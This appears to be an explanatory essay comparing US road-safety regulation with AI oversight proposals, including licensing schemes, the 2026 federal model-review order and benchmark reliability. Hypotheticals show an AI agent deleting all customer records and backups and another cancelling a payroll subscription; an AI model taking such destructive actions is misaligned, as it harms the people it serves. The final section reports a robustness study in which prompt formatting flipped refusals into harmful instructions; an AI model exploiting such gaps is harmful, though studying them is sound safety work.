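# Traffic safety regulation as a model for AI oversight: licensing, removing bad actors and learning from failures

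## How roads are regulated, and what in AI is compared with what

Traffic safety regulation is the laws, agencies and technical standards that governments use to try to prevent deaths on the roads. It covers drivers, vehicles and roads, as well as who pays after a crash and what people learn from it. Writers on AI policy often borrow from it. Some want licences for AI, recalls, or investigators who would study AI failures the way crash investigators study crashes. Some cite it as proof that a government can let a new technology onto the market first and correct it later. Robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software with no person at the wheel, are AI systems that road law already governs.

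An estimated 36,640 people died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026). That is only slightly below the 37,965 deaths of 1956, but Americans now drive several times as far. Road-safety researchers therefore prefer to measure deaths against exposure, meaning the amount of use over which failures occur. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* puts the rate at 6.05 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1956 and 1.08 in 2014. How much of the decline is due to regulation is disputed.

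### The working parts

In the United States, the states license drivers, typically after a written test, an eye test and a short drive with an examiner. A licence is official permission, given in advance and open to withdrawal, to do something the law otherwise forbids. A state can suspend a licence for a time or revoke it, in which case the driver must apply again. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), regulating driver behaviour is a power reserved to the states, and the federal government can only encourage them to adopt certain safety measures by paying states that do and withholding money from states that do not. The federal government also keeps the National Driver Register, which the U.S. Department of Transportation says helps police take drivers with suspended licences off the road.

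The federal government regulates vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards that new cars must meet, for instance on braking, airbags and the strength of the passenger compartment. It also oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer must notify owners of a safety fault and correct it in every affected product. A separate federal agency supervises the companies that run trucks and buses, so its authority covers organisations that may neither build nor drive the vehicles.

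State and local governments build most roads, with federal advice and money. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that over half of US traffic deaths occur on arterial roads, which make up about ten percent of the public network. Heavy traffic must explain part of that, but so does road design. Many road-safety agencies now follow the Safe System approach, in which they plan for human error and hold the designers of roads, vehicles and rules partly responsible for deaths. For example, a barrier down the middle of a highway keeps a moment's inattention from ending in a head-on collision, without requiring anyone to drive better.

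Insurance pays after a crash, and nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability cover. Insurers charge more to people with bad records, which gives drivers a reason to be careful that does not depend on the police. The police may investigate a crash for violations, and NHTSA may investigate it for defects. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, may look for causes and can recommend changes but not order them. In March 2026 the Board reported on two fatal crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but leave a person in charge. Covington (2026), a law firm's survey of the federal rules, reports that the Board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation. The Board also asked NHTSA to write safety rules for the automation.

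### Who approves a car

The United States uses self-certification, which lets carmakers approve their own cars. NHTSA publishes a standard, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets it, and the vehicle goes on sale. The agency checks afterwards by testing cars and investigating when something looks wrong. European countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before anyone can sell it. A testing body examines sample vehicles, the authority certifies the whole type, and the carmaker must then show that the cars leaving the factory still match the samples.

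Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, considers the American arrangement a structural advantage in developing automated vehicles. A test of that view began on 3 September 2026, when Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the day service began. According to NHTSA's record of the case, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification rested on deciding that certain standards did not apply to such a car. Tesla has since answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that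 the public version of its answer contains no information.

Zoox, another robotaxi company whose cars lack manual controls, petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and received one in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Covington explains that the agency must generally find that such an exemption serves the public interest and that the car is at least as safe as a compliant one, and that the exemption limits how many vehicles the company may run and for how long. Zoox and Tesla therefore put similar cars on the street within months of each other, but Zoox did so after a public finding about safety, while Tesla relied on its own certification.

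Neither route includes a driving test. Vehicle standards were written on the assumption that a licensed human would drive, and NHTSA still treats the safety of the vehicle separately from how well it is driven. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. The proposal kept the required stopping distances but, Covington reports, set aside whether the software brakes at the right moments. NHTSA does plan to fill that gap. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules describes future tests of driving software in the areas where it would be the "sole driver". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a strategy in September that promises the first competency standards for automated vehicles, though the law firm Holland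 & Knight (2026) points out that the strategy itself is not binding. Meanwhile, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, NHTSA regulates the software as motor vehicle equipment, so faults in it lead to recalls.

The old division between state and federal duties therefore fits robotaxis badly. States might expect to license the software if it counts as the driver, but the federal government regulates it if it counts as part of the car. Federal officials want one national standard. The association of state highway officials replies, in the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, that vehicle design and performance are a federal duty, but that state and local governments should keep control of key parts of the rules for automated vehicles on the road.

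### From writing standards to ordering recalls

American carmakers had no federal safety standards to meet until 1966. According to Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving Meets Regulation NHTSA and the Next 50 Years*, most buyers did not want to pay extra for seat belts or padded interiors, and manufacturers saw little profit in offering them. After Ralph Nader argued in a bestselling book that carmakers were selling dangerous designs and letting drivers take the blame, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a dissenting vote. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the fullest account of what followed, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, explains that Congress wanted the new agency to force the industry to develop safety technology it would not have developed on its own, with cost a secondary concern. Congress added the power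 to oversee recalls almost as an afterthought.

Within a decade, recalls had gone from an afterthought to NHTSA's main business. Carmakers could challenge a safety standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which the agency could hardly supply when the rule was meant to bring that technology into use. The same courts were lenient towards the agency on recalls. NHTSA only had to show more than a trivial number of failures in a part that mattered for safety. It did not have to show what had caused them or that anyone had been hurt, and even owners' misuse was no defence if the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

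Public opinion pushed the same way. One standard led carmakers to fit 1974 models with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the occupants buckled up. Motorists hated it, and Congress banned it that year, although advocates estimated that it might save ten thousand lives annually. In the same law, Congress made recall repairs free to owners and doubled the fines. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980. When NHTSA returned to writing rules in earnest, after 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst attribute this shift to a legal culture that distrusts restraints imposed in advance and accepts penalties afterwards.

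Cary Coglianese, a law professor whose 2013 testimony to Congress they quote, disputes this. He found that NHTSA kept issuing many rules after its defeats, that recalls did not rise after the court decisions, and that courts had not struck down the agency's rules especially often. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the number of rules or their importance. By Coglianese's own count, the agency's output fell from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 in the next. In NHTSA's own review of 43 standards in force in 2002, only ten had a demonstrable link to lives saved, and all ten had roots in the years 1968 to 1974. The agency seems to have retreated from forcing new technology, but it is less certain that the courts caused the retreat. Mashaw and Harfst themselves call the long lull after 1986 over-determined, because presidents and Congress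 also held the agency back.

The U.S. Department of Transportation credits the standards with saving more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. Mashaw and Harfst object to an earlier NHTSA estimate because all eighteen life-saving technologies it credited to standards for passenger cars had appeared in some cars before a standard required them, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the requirement took effect. NHTSA also estimated that without any of the safety technologies it studied, the death rate for vehicle occupants would still have fallen from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25, so the technologies cut that year's rate by about 43 percent, though most of the decline since 1960 had other causes. Safer cars clearly saved a great many people, but it is much harder to say how many of them were saved by regulation.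 Mashaw and Harfst are more critical of recalls, finding no solid evidence that the safety benefits come near the costs.

### The parts of an AI system

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on data. ChatGPT and the software in robotaxis both run on such models, though in different forms. A version is one fixed set of weights, released under a name and usually replaced within months. A running copy is one instance of a version working on one task, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same version at once. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as e-mail or a database, so that it can carry out a task in steps as well as write about it.

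The developer builds the model. The deployer uses it to offer a service, such as a bookkeeping program or a customer helpline. The user gives the model tasks. One company may be both developer and deployer, as robotaxi companies often are. Some developers publish a model with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run a copy on their own machines, where the developer can't see or change it.

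On the roads, the driver, the car and the company that built it are easy to tell apart. It is not obvious what corresponds to each of these in AI, so people who agree that AI should be regulated like cars may mean quite different things.

| Match | What road law does with the counterpart | Where automated vehicles already show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI user as driver | Licenses a person and suspends the licence after violations | A driver using driver assistance must still supervise the car |
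| Model as driver | Tests skill before allowing anyone on the road alone | NHTSA's planned tests of software as sole driver |
| Model as vehicle | Sets product standards and has faults corrected in every copy | NHTSA's treatment of driving software as vehicle equipment |
| Developer as carmaker | Makes a company certify its product, report defects and pay for repairs | Tesla's certification of the Cybercab |
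| Deployer as fleet owner | Supervises the company that puts vehicles to work | Federal truck-safety rules for companies that run driverless trucks |

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer records, and the agent deletes all the records, including the backups. An employee had typed a one-line instruction. The firm that supplied the agent had given it permission to delete anything. A third company had supplied the underlying model, and later tests show that this version occasionally interprets ambiguous clean-up tasks in the most drastic way.

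If the employee is the driver, the failure is careless operation, and the remedy is training, or a licence for anyone who gives an agent such powers, with suspension for people who misuse it. If the model is the driver, the employee is closer to a passenger who named a destination, and the model should lose its permission to work on live records until it passes a test on ambiguous instructions. If the model is a vehicle, its drastic reading of the instruction is a defect. Every copy of that version has the same tendency, so all of them need correcting, whether or not this copy was at fault. If the developer is the carmaker, it must make the correction, and it must also test for such faults before release and tell customers and the regulator when one is found. If the agent's supplier is a fleet owner, it has to explain why it deployed the agent with unlimited permission to delete, and a regulator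 could restrict its business until it stops doing so.

These remedies can be combined. After a single truck crash, the driver may lose their licence, the haulage firm may lose its authority to operate, and the brakes may be recalled. But each remedy misses something. Training one employee leaves every other customer exposed to the same version. Correcting the version doesn't stop suppliers from granting permissions carelessly. If the model has open weights, the developer may be unable to correct the copies. And none of the five matches covers the database itself, which let one command destroy both the records and the backups, and is most comparable to a road without a barrier.

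### What the comparison has to prove

People use the comparison to support different proposals. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues from the failures of self-driving cars that regulators should set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits for them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) draws nearly the opposite lesson. Its model for governing innovation combines firm standards for mature technology with defect oversight for technology that is still changing. Others compare AI users to drivers and would require a licence to use powerful AI. European lawmakers instead treated AI as a product. As Hatz (2025) observes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the EU's AI Act draws on risk management from product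 safety law. In *Automated Driving Meets Regulation*, the lawyer Daniel Malone and the consultant John Creamer doubt that the American system suits even the software in cars.

Cars and AI models are both useful, dangerous and made by large companies, but these similarities do not establish whether AI should be licensed. Applying a road safety tool to AI requires evidence that the tool works on the roads, which the history of recalls suggests one should not assume, and that AI shares the features that make it work there. For example, to the extent that suspending a driver's licence works, it does so because the dangerous driver is one identifiable person who wants to keep the licence and whose absence makes the road safer. Where those conditions do not hold, a suspension may have little practical effect.

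Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, reasonably argues that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can provide concepts, help people avoid past mistakes or make it possible to discuss a bold proposal, and finding out why a policy would not transfer is also a lesson. This supports using the comparison to think about AI oversight, but anyone who wants to copy an institution still has to show that the features that make it work would carry over to AI.

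Road regulation relies on several features of drivers and cars. Drivers are separate individuals, so a state can remove one without affecting the others, whereas running copies of a version of an AI model share the same weights. Driving skill can be tested, at least roughly, because someone who handles one junction well will probably handle the next. Software's skill may not carry over so well. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that an automated car may drive the same street differently in the morning and the afternoon, perhaps only because the sun has moved. Fault can usually be traced to a person or a part. Malone and Creamer, writing in Mobility Engineering, expect this to become harder as owners add features and miss updates, until each car fails in its own circumstances. They advise readers to be prepared for root causes that nobody can identify.

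The other two features concern the failures themselves. Each crash may be terrible for a few people, but it does limited harm to the country as a whole. Crashes are also frequent, so a bad design or a dangerous junction shows up in the statistics within a few years. American vehicle regulation depends heavily on both features, because letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall defective ones later is tolerable only if early failures are small enough to bear and common enough to notice. Robotaxi failures still largely meet these conditions because they tend to involve one car at a time, but the failures of an AI agent with access to the records of ten thousand companies may not.

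## Licensing: who or what would hold the licence

A licence lifts a general ban for particular holders, which distinguishes it from several similar arrangements. Registration puts a person or thing on an official list. When owners register a car, the state learns whom to contact about it, but not how well they drive. In certification, a certifier vouches for a person's skill or a product's conformity to a standard, but the certificate is usually optional. Stanford University offers one in artificial intelligence, but nobody needs it to build or use an AI system. Product approval, such as European type approval, applies to a design, so it covers every buyer of the car, however well they drive. American self-certification comes close to a licence because carmakers may not sell a car without it, but they issue it themselves, so nobody else can refuse it.

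### What a driving licence does

A driving licence keeps people who fail a basic test from driving alone. It also ties a name and a face to a driving record, so the police can find out who was driving and whether that person has offended before. The risk of losing the licence gives drivers a reason to obey the rules. Licensing also lets a state grant permission in stages, and researchers have measured the effect in many places.

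Under graduated licensing, new drivers may at first drive only with a licensed adult in the car, usually for a fixed number of months. They may then drive alone under restrictions, such as a ban on late-night driving or a limit on passengers, before they get a full licence. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies of such schemes in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. The studies compared the crash rates of whole populations before and after a scheme began, or in places with and without one, and none was a randomised trial.

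Crash rates also change for reasons other than licensing, so most of the studies used older drivers as a comparison group. In one, crashes per 10,000 sixteen-year-olds fell by 34 percent, from 387 to 256. But crashes among people aged 25 and over fell by 13 percent in the same period, so the reviewers put the adjusted fall at 21 percent. The studies differed too much to combine into one estimate, so the table gives medians, with the range in brackets, for adjusted crashes per head of population.

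| Crashes | Fall in first year after the scheme began | Fall by last year studied |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, age 16 | 11% (6% to 29%) | 15.5% (8% to 27%) |
| Injury crashes, age 16 | 27.5% (6% to 41%) | 21% (2% to 46%) |
| All crashes, all teenagers | 5.5% (4% to 7%) | 9.5% (1% rise to 16% fall) |
| Injury crashes, all teenagers | 14% (4% to 23%) | 20% (7% to 36%) |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain, because each figure rests on a handful of studies and nearly half of the 34 studies made no statistical correction for other influences. Graduated licensing also delays full licences, so part of the fall in crashes per head of population may come from teenagers driving less. The few studies that counted crashes per licensed driver do not settle this, because their adjusted first-year results ranged from a 27 percent rise to a 73 percent fall.

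It matters to anyone borrowing the idea whether the benefit comes from what new drivers learn or from what the law stops them doing, though a government that wants fewer injured teenagers may not mind. Russell and colleagues could not say which parts of the schemes had the most effect. But they cite an earlier review that found no evidence that formally trained drivers crash less, and several studies in which driver education was associated with more crashes, perhaps because the courses put more young people on the road. This suggests that the restrictions matter more than the teaching.

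### Licensing the user

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, takes the comparison most literally. Its first premise is that people can do serious harm with advanced AI, through malice or carelessness. The second is that existing law leaves a gap, since the EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on developers and does not specifically deal with people who set out to misuse a system. The third is that licensing has a record of protecting the public by controlling who may do dangerous things. The proposal concludes that if a little technical and ethical training would reduce misuse, people should have to complete some before they use an advanced system.

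The training would take an estimated five to twelve hours, including an exam, and could be entirely online. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit the issuers. Deployers would have to check that every customer had a licence and would face penalties if they did not. One licence would cover all advanced systems. The proposers would make it permanent, though they concede that fast progress in AI might justify an expiry date.

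The premise about training is the weakest. If formal instruction does not reduce crashes among new drivers, a few hours online may not make AI users much safer, and someone planning a fraud can pass an ethics exam. Firearm licensing deals with bad intentions through background checks, but the proposers leave these out to keep the licence cheap and quick to introduce. That is a strange choice for a scheme aimed largely at malicious use. The deployers' checks would still link a name to each account, which might deter some people, but simple registration would also do this.

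The proposers expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to win the most customers when people can choose their issuer. They count this as an advantage because people would adopt licences quickly. But competing for customers also gives every issuer a reason to make the exam easy, so government audits would have to stop the standard from falling across the whole market.

The proposal suggests requiring a licence for everyone who uses a system in the AI Act's high-risk category. That category depends mostly on what a system is for, such as sorting job applications, and much less on how capable it is. A recruiter who used such a system would therefore need a licence, while someone who asked a general-purpose chatbot for help breaking into a company's network might not.

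One commenter on the forum objects that every licence rests on the threat of force, that committees and pressure groups would fill the exam with arbitrary rules, and that politicians would use it to keep out competitors. The commenter also does not want China and Russia to have a vote on what software people may run. Driving licences rest on the threat of force too, so that objection shows only that the benefits must be worth the coercion. The worry about arbitrary rules is harder to answer, because driving examiners can use a century of crashes to decide what to test, while nobody has a comparable record of how ordinary people come to do harm with AI.

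Graduated licensing suggests a different user licence, one that restricts what beginners can do. The employee whose agent deleted the customer records might have started with an agent that could only propose deletions and, after some months without trouble, been given one that could carry them out. But an employer can arrange that in the software's settings, and it is unclear what a state licence would add.

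### Licensing the engineer

Sharma (2025) proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* licensing the people who build commercial AI products, much as states license doctors. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of competence, and would have to follow technical and ethical rules that the profession wrote and enforced. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

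The argument for licensing engineers starts from the claim that harmful AI comes from engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Buyers cannot see inside the products, so they cannot reward careful companies. Governments lack the expertise to fix this, and people who sue technology companies seldom win. The remaining option is to license the engineers themselves. A licensed engineer would have a reason to refuse bad instructions, because refusing may lose them a job but malpractice could end their career.

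Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies and researchers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction within months, building, testing and deploying some in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and concluded that none was ready for real patients. The example supports the first premise well, because other specialists could recognise the mistakes and a competent engineer could have avoided them.

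Professional licensing is less helpful for the most capable models. A profession can only punish malpractice if its members agree on what good practice is, and Sharma acknowledges that even developers cannot say exactly how an AI system reaches its decisions. When a model interprets an ambiguous instruction in a destructive way, it may be that nobody has broken a professional rule.

Responsibility is also more spread out than in an operating theatre. One team chooses the training data, another runs the tests, and a customer's engineers may decide what the finished agent can delete. A firm could make one licensed engineer sign for the whole product, as civil engineers sign for a bridge, but it would then have an incentive to pick the engineer most willing to sign. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of the idea but is not sure it is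 feasible. Traffic law offers no precedent, since it licenses drivers but not car designers.

### Licensing the developer

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away from a company that failed to meet safety standards. The case for licensing developers is that the worst dangers come from the most capable models, and that only a few companies can afford to build them. A regulator could therefore know every licence holder by name, which no regulator of AI users could do. The threat of losing its licence might also worry a very rich company more than a fine.

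The campaign group ControlAI proposes a more detailed scheme. A developer would need a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Companies that rent out computing power would also need a licence. The threshold is useful because a regulator can apply it before a model exists. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so under a fixed threshold they will be able to train increasingly capable models without a licence.

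Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replies to Altman. It calls a licence an inherently anti-competitive "vehicle for incumbent enrichment", and insufficient if it covers only the largest companies. It is more favourable to his suggestion of safety standards and a new federal agency.

Drivers do not compete with one another for customers, so experienced drivers gain little by making the test harder for beginners. An established AI company might gain a great deal from a harder test, and a large one can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more sales. A high threshold for needing a licence would let small companies pay nothing until they grow, but their models would escape supervision. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the danger but make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. No threshold answers both of the Brookings complaints,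 though public money for testing small companies' models might make entry easier.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) questions the whole approach of setting and enforcing standards for developing and deploying models. It argues that such rules may not help if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten catastrophe. Taking away a developer's licence offers little protection against a single failure too large to recover from, so the regulator would have to spot the danger in advance.

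### Licensing the deployment: California's driverless cars

California already permits AI drivers in stages. Under the rules described in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), manufacturers must test their vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy them. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

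The stages resemble graduated licensing, and the reasoning is similar, since a beginner's mistakes do less damage under supervision. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each road death, so 50,000 miles may reveal that a system drives badly but can't show how often it would kill someone. Much of the evidence that it is safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

The rules also let the state restrict a permit without ending it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather that the department may impose when public safety requires them. An ordinary driving licence has no fleet limit and doesn't need one, because each new licence holder adds only one driver to the road. A company with a deployment permit could add thousands, all with the same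 faults.

A driver is still the same person a year after passing the test, but a company may replace its software several times in that period. A licence for a single version would soon be out of date, and a licence for all future versions would cover software that nobody has tested. A reasonable compromise seems to be to license the company for a particular service and require it to report important changes.

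An equivalent for AI agents would license a deployment, meaning a particular model with particular tools doing a particular job. A company might first run its bookkeeping agent on copies of real accounts, then on live accounts with a person approving each payment, and only later let it pay small bills alone. This keeps the restriction of risky activity, which is the part of graduated licensing that the evidence supports best. But AI agents do many more kinds of work than cars do, and a regulator would need to know something about each. The scheme would be more manageable if it applied only to jobs where a mistake could do serious harm.

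### The American framework of 2026

The US government has created a voluntary process that resembles licensing for AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

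Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but had not published it by mid-October.

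Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and argues at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After the action against Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. Earlier that month, before the withdrawal, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) had taken the disclaimer more seriously, judging that the order ruled out mandatory licensing but built the government tests that a workable mandatory system would need.

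Federal purchasing could make the review compulsory more quietly. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that the leading developers all want to sell to the government. Agencies could first favour bidders whose models had been through the review, and later refuse the others. The federal security programme for cloud services similarly began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and eventually entered the law. Contractors can also pass such requirements down to their suppliers, so a developer with no government contract might still have to comply. A condition of sale is weaker than a licence, though, because a company that gives up government sales can still release its model to everyone else.

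The American arrangement only partly fits the definition of a licence. No general law forbids a developer to release a model before the government has seen it. In the summer of 2026, however, one company had to withdraw its models until the government relented, and another held back a launch until the government agreed. Conner is right that those two companies needed the government's permission, but two cases within a month do not show how the government will treat the next developer, especially while its rules remain secret.

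The secrecy removes much of what makes a driving licence fair. A learner driver can read the rules and knows roughly what the examiner will ask. Tillipman accepts that the tests should stay confidential, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass them, but argues that the standard should be public and that companies need a way to challenge a decision. At present the agency can designate a model without a request from its developer, and the order creates no right to contest the result. Designation is also a warning about what a model can do, so it does not certify that the model is safe. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Conner worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to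 the other.

The old complaint about incumbents has also returned. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies, mostly leaving out small and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the government to publish the framework. They object to the secrecy, which a government could end without giving up the review.

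### A model at home, and an agent with a licensed user

If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer, a user licence would apply to them in principle, but no deployer would check it and no police officer could see the model running. An engineer's licence would not cover a hobbyist who modifies the model without selling anything. A developer's licence or a release permit could work only before publication, because the developer loses control of the weights afterwards, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If the developer is abroad, regulators may not have even that opportunity.

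Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said the American framework would exempt open-weight models. The reporters note that such models had not yet matched the best American ones, which makes the exemption easier to defend for now. It becomes harder to defend as they improve, because a dangerous capability that the government would have reviewed in a closed model could then appear in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

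A law that did cover open weights would face trouble in American courts. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. One difficulty is that publishing weights might count as speech. Free speech law does not protect a right to drive, but a government that requires permission to publish normally needs clear standards, quick decisions and a way to challenge its decisions in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building these protections into any licence for weights, whether or not judges decide that weights are speech.

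In much of the United States, a person can drive without a licence on private land, because the danger mostly stays there. A model on a home computer can do damage elsewhere once it connects to the internet. The closest equivalent to a public road may be the online services it has to use to do that damage, such as banks and cloud providers. Their operators can demand to know who is responsible for an account even when nobody can inspect the model behind it.

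The other hard case is an AI agent that acts for someone with a valid licence. For example, a user who has passed the exam might sensibly ask an agent to cut a company's software bills, and the agent might cancel the subscription that runs the payroll. *The AI Driver's Licence* concedes that its scheme cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely, even when its user acts responsibly. Licensing the developer would not necessarily help either, because the same agent may be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. Licensing engineers might help if the engineer who gave the agent the power to cancel subscriptions had to answer for that decision.

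A deployment permit fits this case best, because it can set conditions on the power that caused the harm. It might require the supplier to make the agent ask for approval before cancelling anything, much as California can restrict a fleet to certain streets. But requiring a person to approve each action only works if that person understands what they are approving.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles separate remote drivers, who control a vehicle from a distance, from remote assistants, who advise it while the software keeps driving. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state originally proposed a special permit for both, but the final rules require one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence. With AI agents, someone who occasionally asks for a hotel booking probably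 needs neither a permit nor a licence, but it might be worth testing whether someone who spends the day approving an agent's payments notices the bad ones.

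## Driving tests, crash tests and tests of AI models

Before granting a licence, an authority usually sets a test to predict how the driver, car or AI model will behave afterwards, in situations that no examiner saw. Passing the test is evidence about those situations only if something connects them to the test.

### What connects a test to the road

A practical driving test usually lasts less than an hour and covers some junctions, a few lane changes and perhaps some parking, probably in daylight. The examiner is unlikely to see a child run into the road or a patch of black ice, yet the state lets people who pass drive in almost any conditions for years. This is reasonable because the examiner knows a lot about the candidate before the test starts. The candidate can see, recognises a child or a dog from any angle, has had at least sixteen years or so to learn how people behave, and does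 not want to get hurt. Someone who stops for a pedestrian during the test will almost certainly stop for a pedestrian in unusual clothes. The test only has to check the few things that people don't learn from ordinary life, such as who gives way at a junction.

Even so, new drivers who have passed the test crash more often than experienced drivers. But they mostly make familiar mistakes, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, so the legislators who write graduated licensing laws know what to restrict. Driving software that passed the same test would deserve less confidence, because it has no fear of injury and may not, as Missy Cummings observed, drive the same street the same way twice.

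In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier at a set speed and measure what happens to the dummies inside. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can infer this from physics because they know which quantities matter, such as the car's speed and construction.

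The inference works for lower speeds but not for other kinds of crash. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Some carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the Institute tested seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Engineers could still use physics to explain the weakness once they had found it, and to design a test for it.

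### Benchmarks for AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that governments wrongly treat benchmarks like crash tests. Governments that require testing before release, as the EU does in its AI Act, assume that a model with a safe score will behave safely in use. To make that inference, a regulator would have to know which features of a situation affect the model's behaviour. Nobody knows this for current models, which depend on billions of learned correlations. Researchers have repeatedly found models scoring well by exploiting accidental patterns in the test data. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after release.

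Stanovsky and colleagues showed how fragile the scores are by testing 11 models on 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark, ten from each of 16 categories. Software produced 20 versions of each request, changing the surrounding instructions and their formatting but not the request itself. Another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score was at least 5 percentage points higher under the best wording than under the worst, and for one model the gap reached 20 points. Sometimes a model refused a request when the prompt used lower-case letters but gave instructions for carrying it out when they were changed to capitals.

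Five points is eight requests out of 160, and twenty points is 32, which is a large difference for a change of formatting. Some of the variation may be noise, because the judging model makes mistakes and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as one tries more wordings, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. For the median model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings differed significantly, while chance alone would produce about one in twenty.

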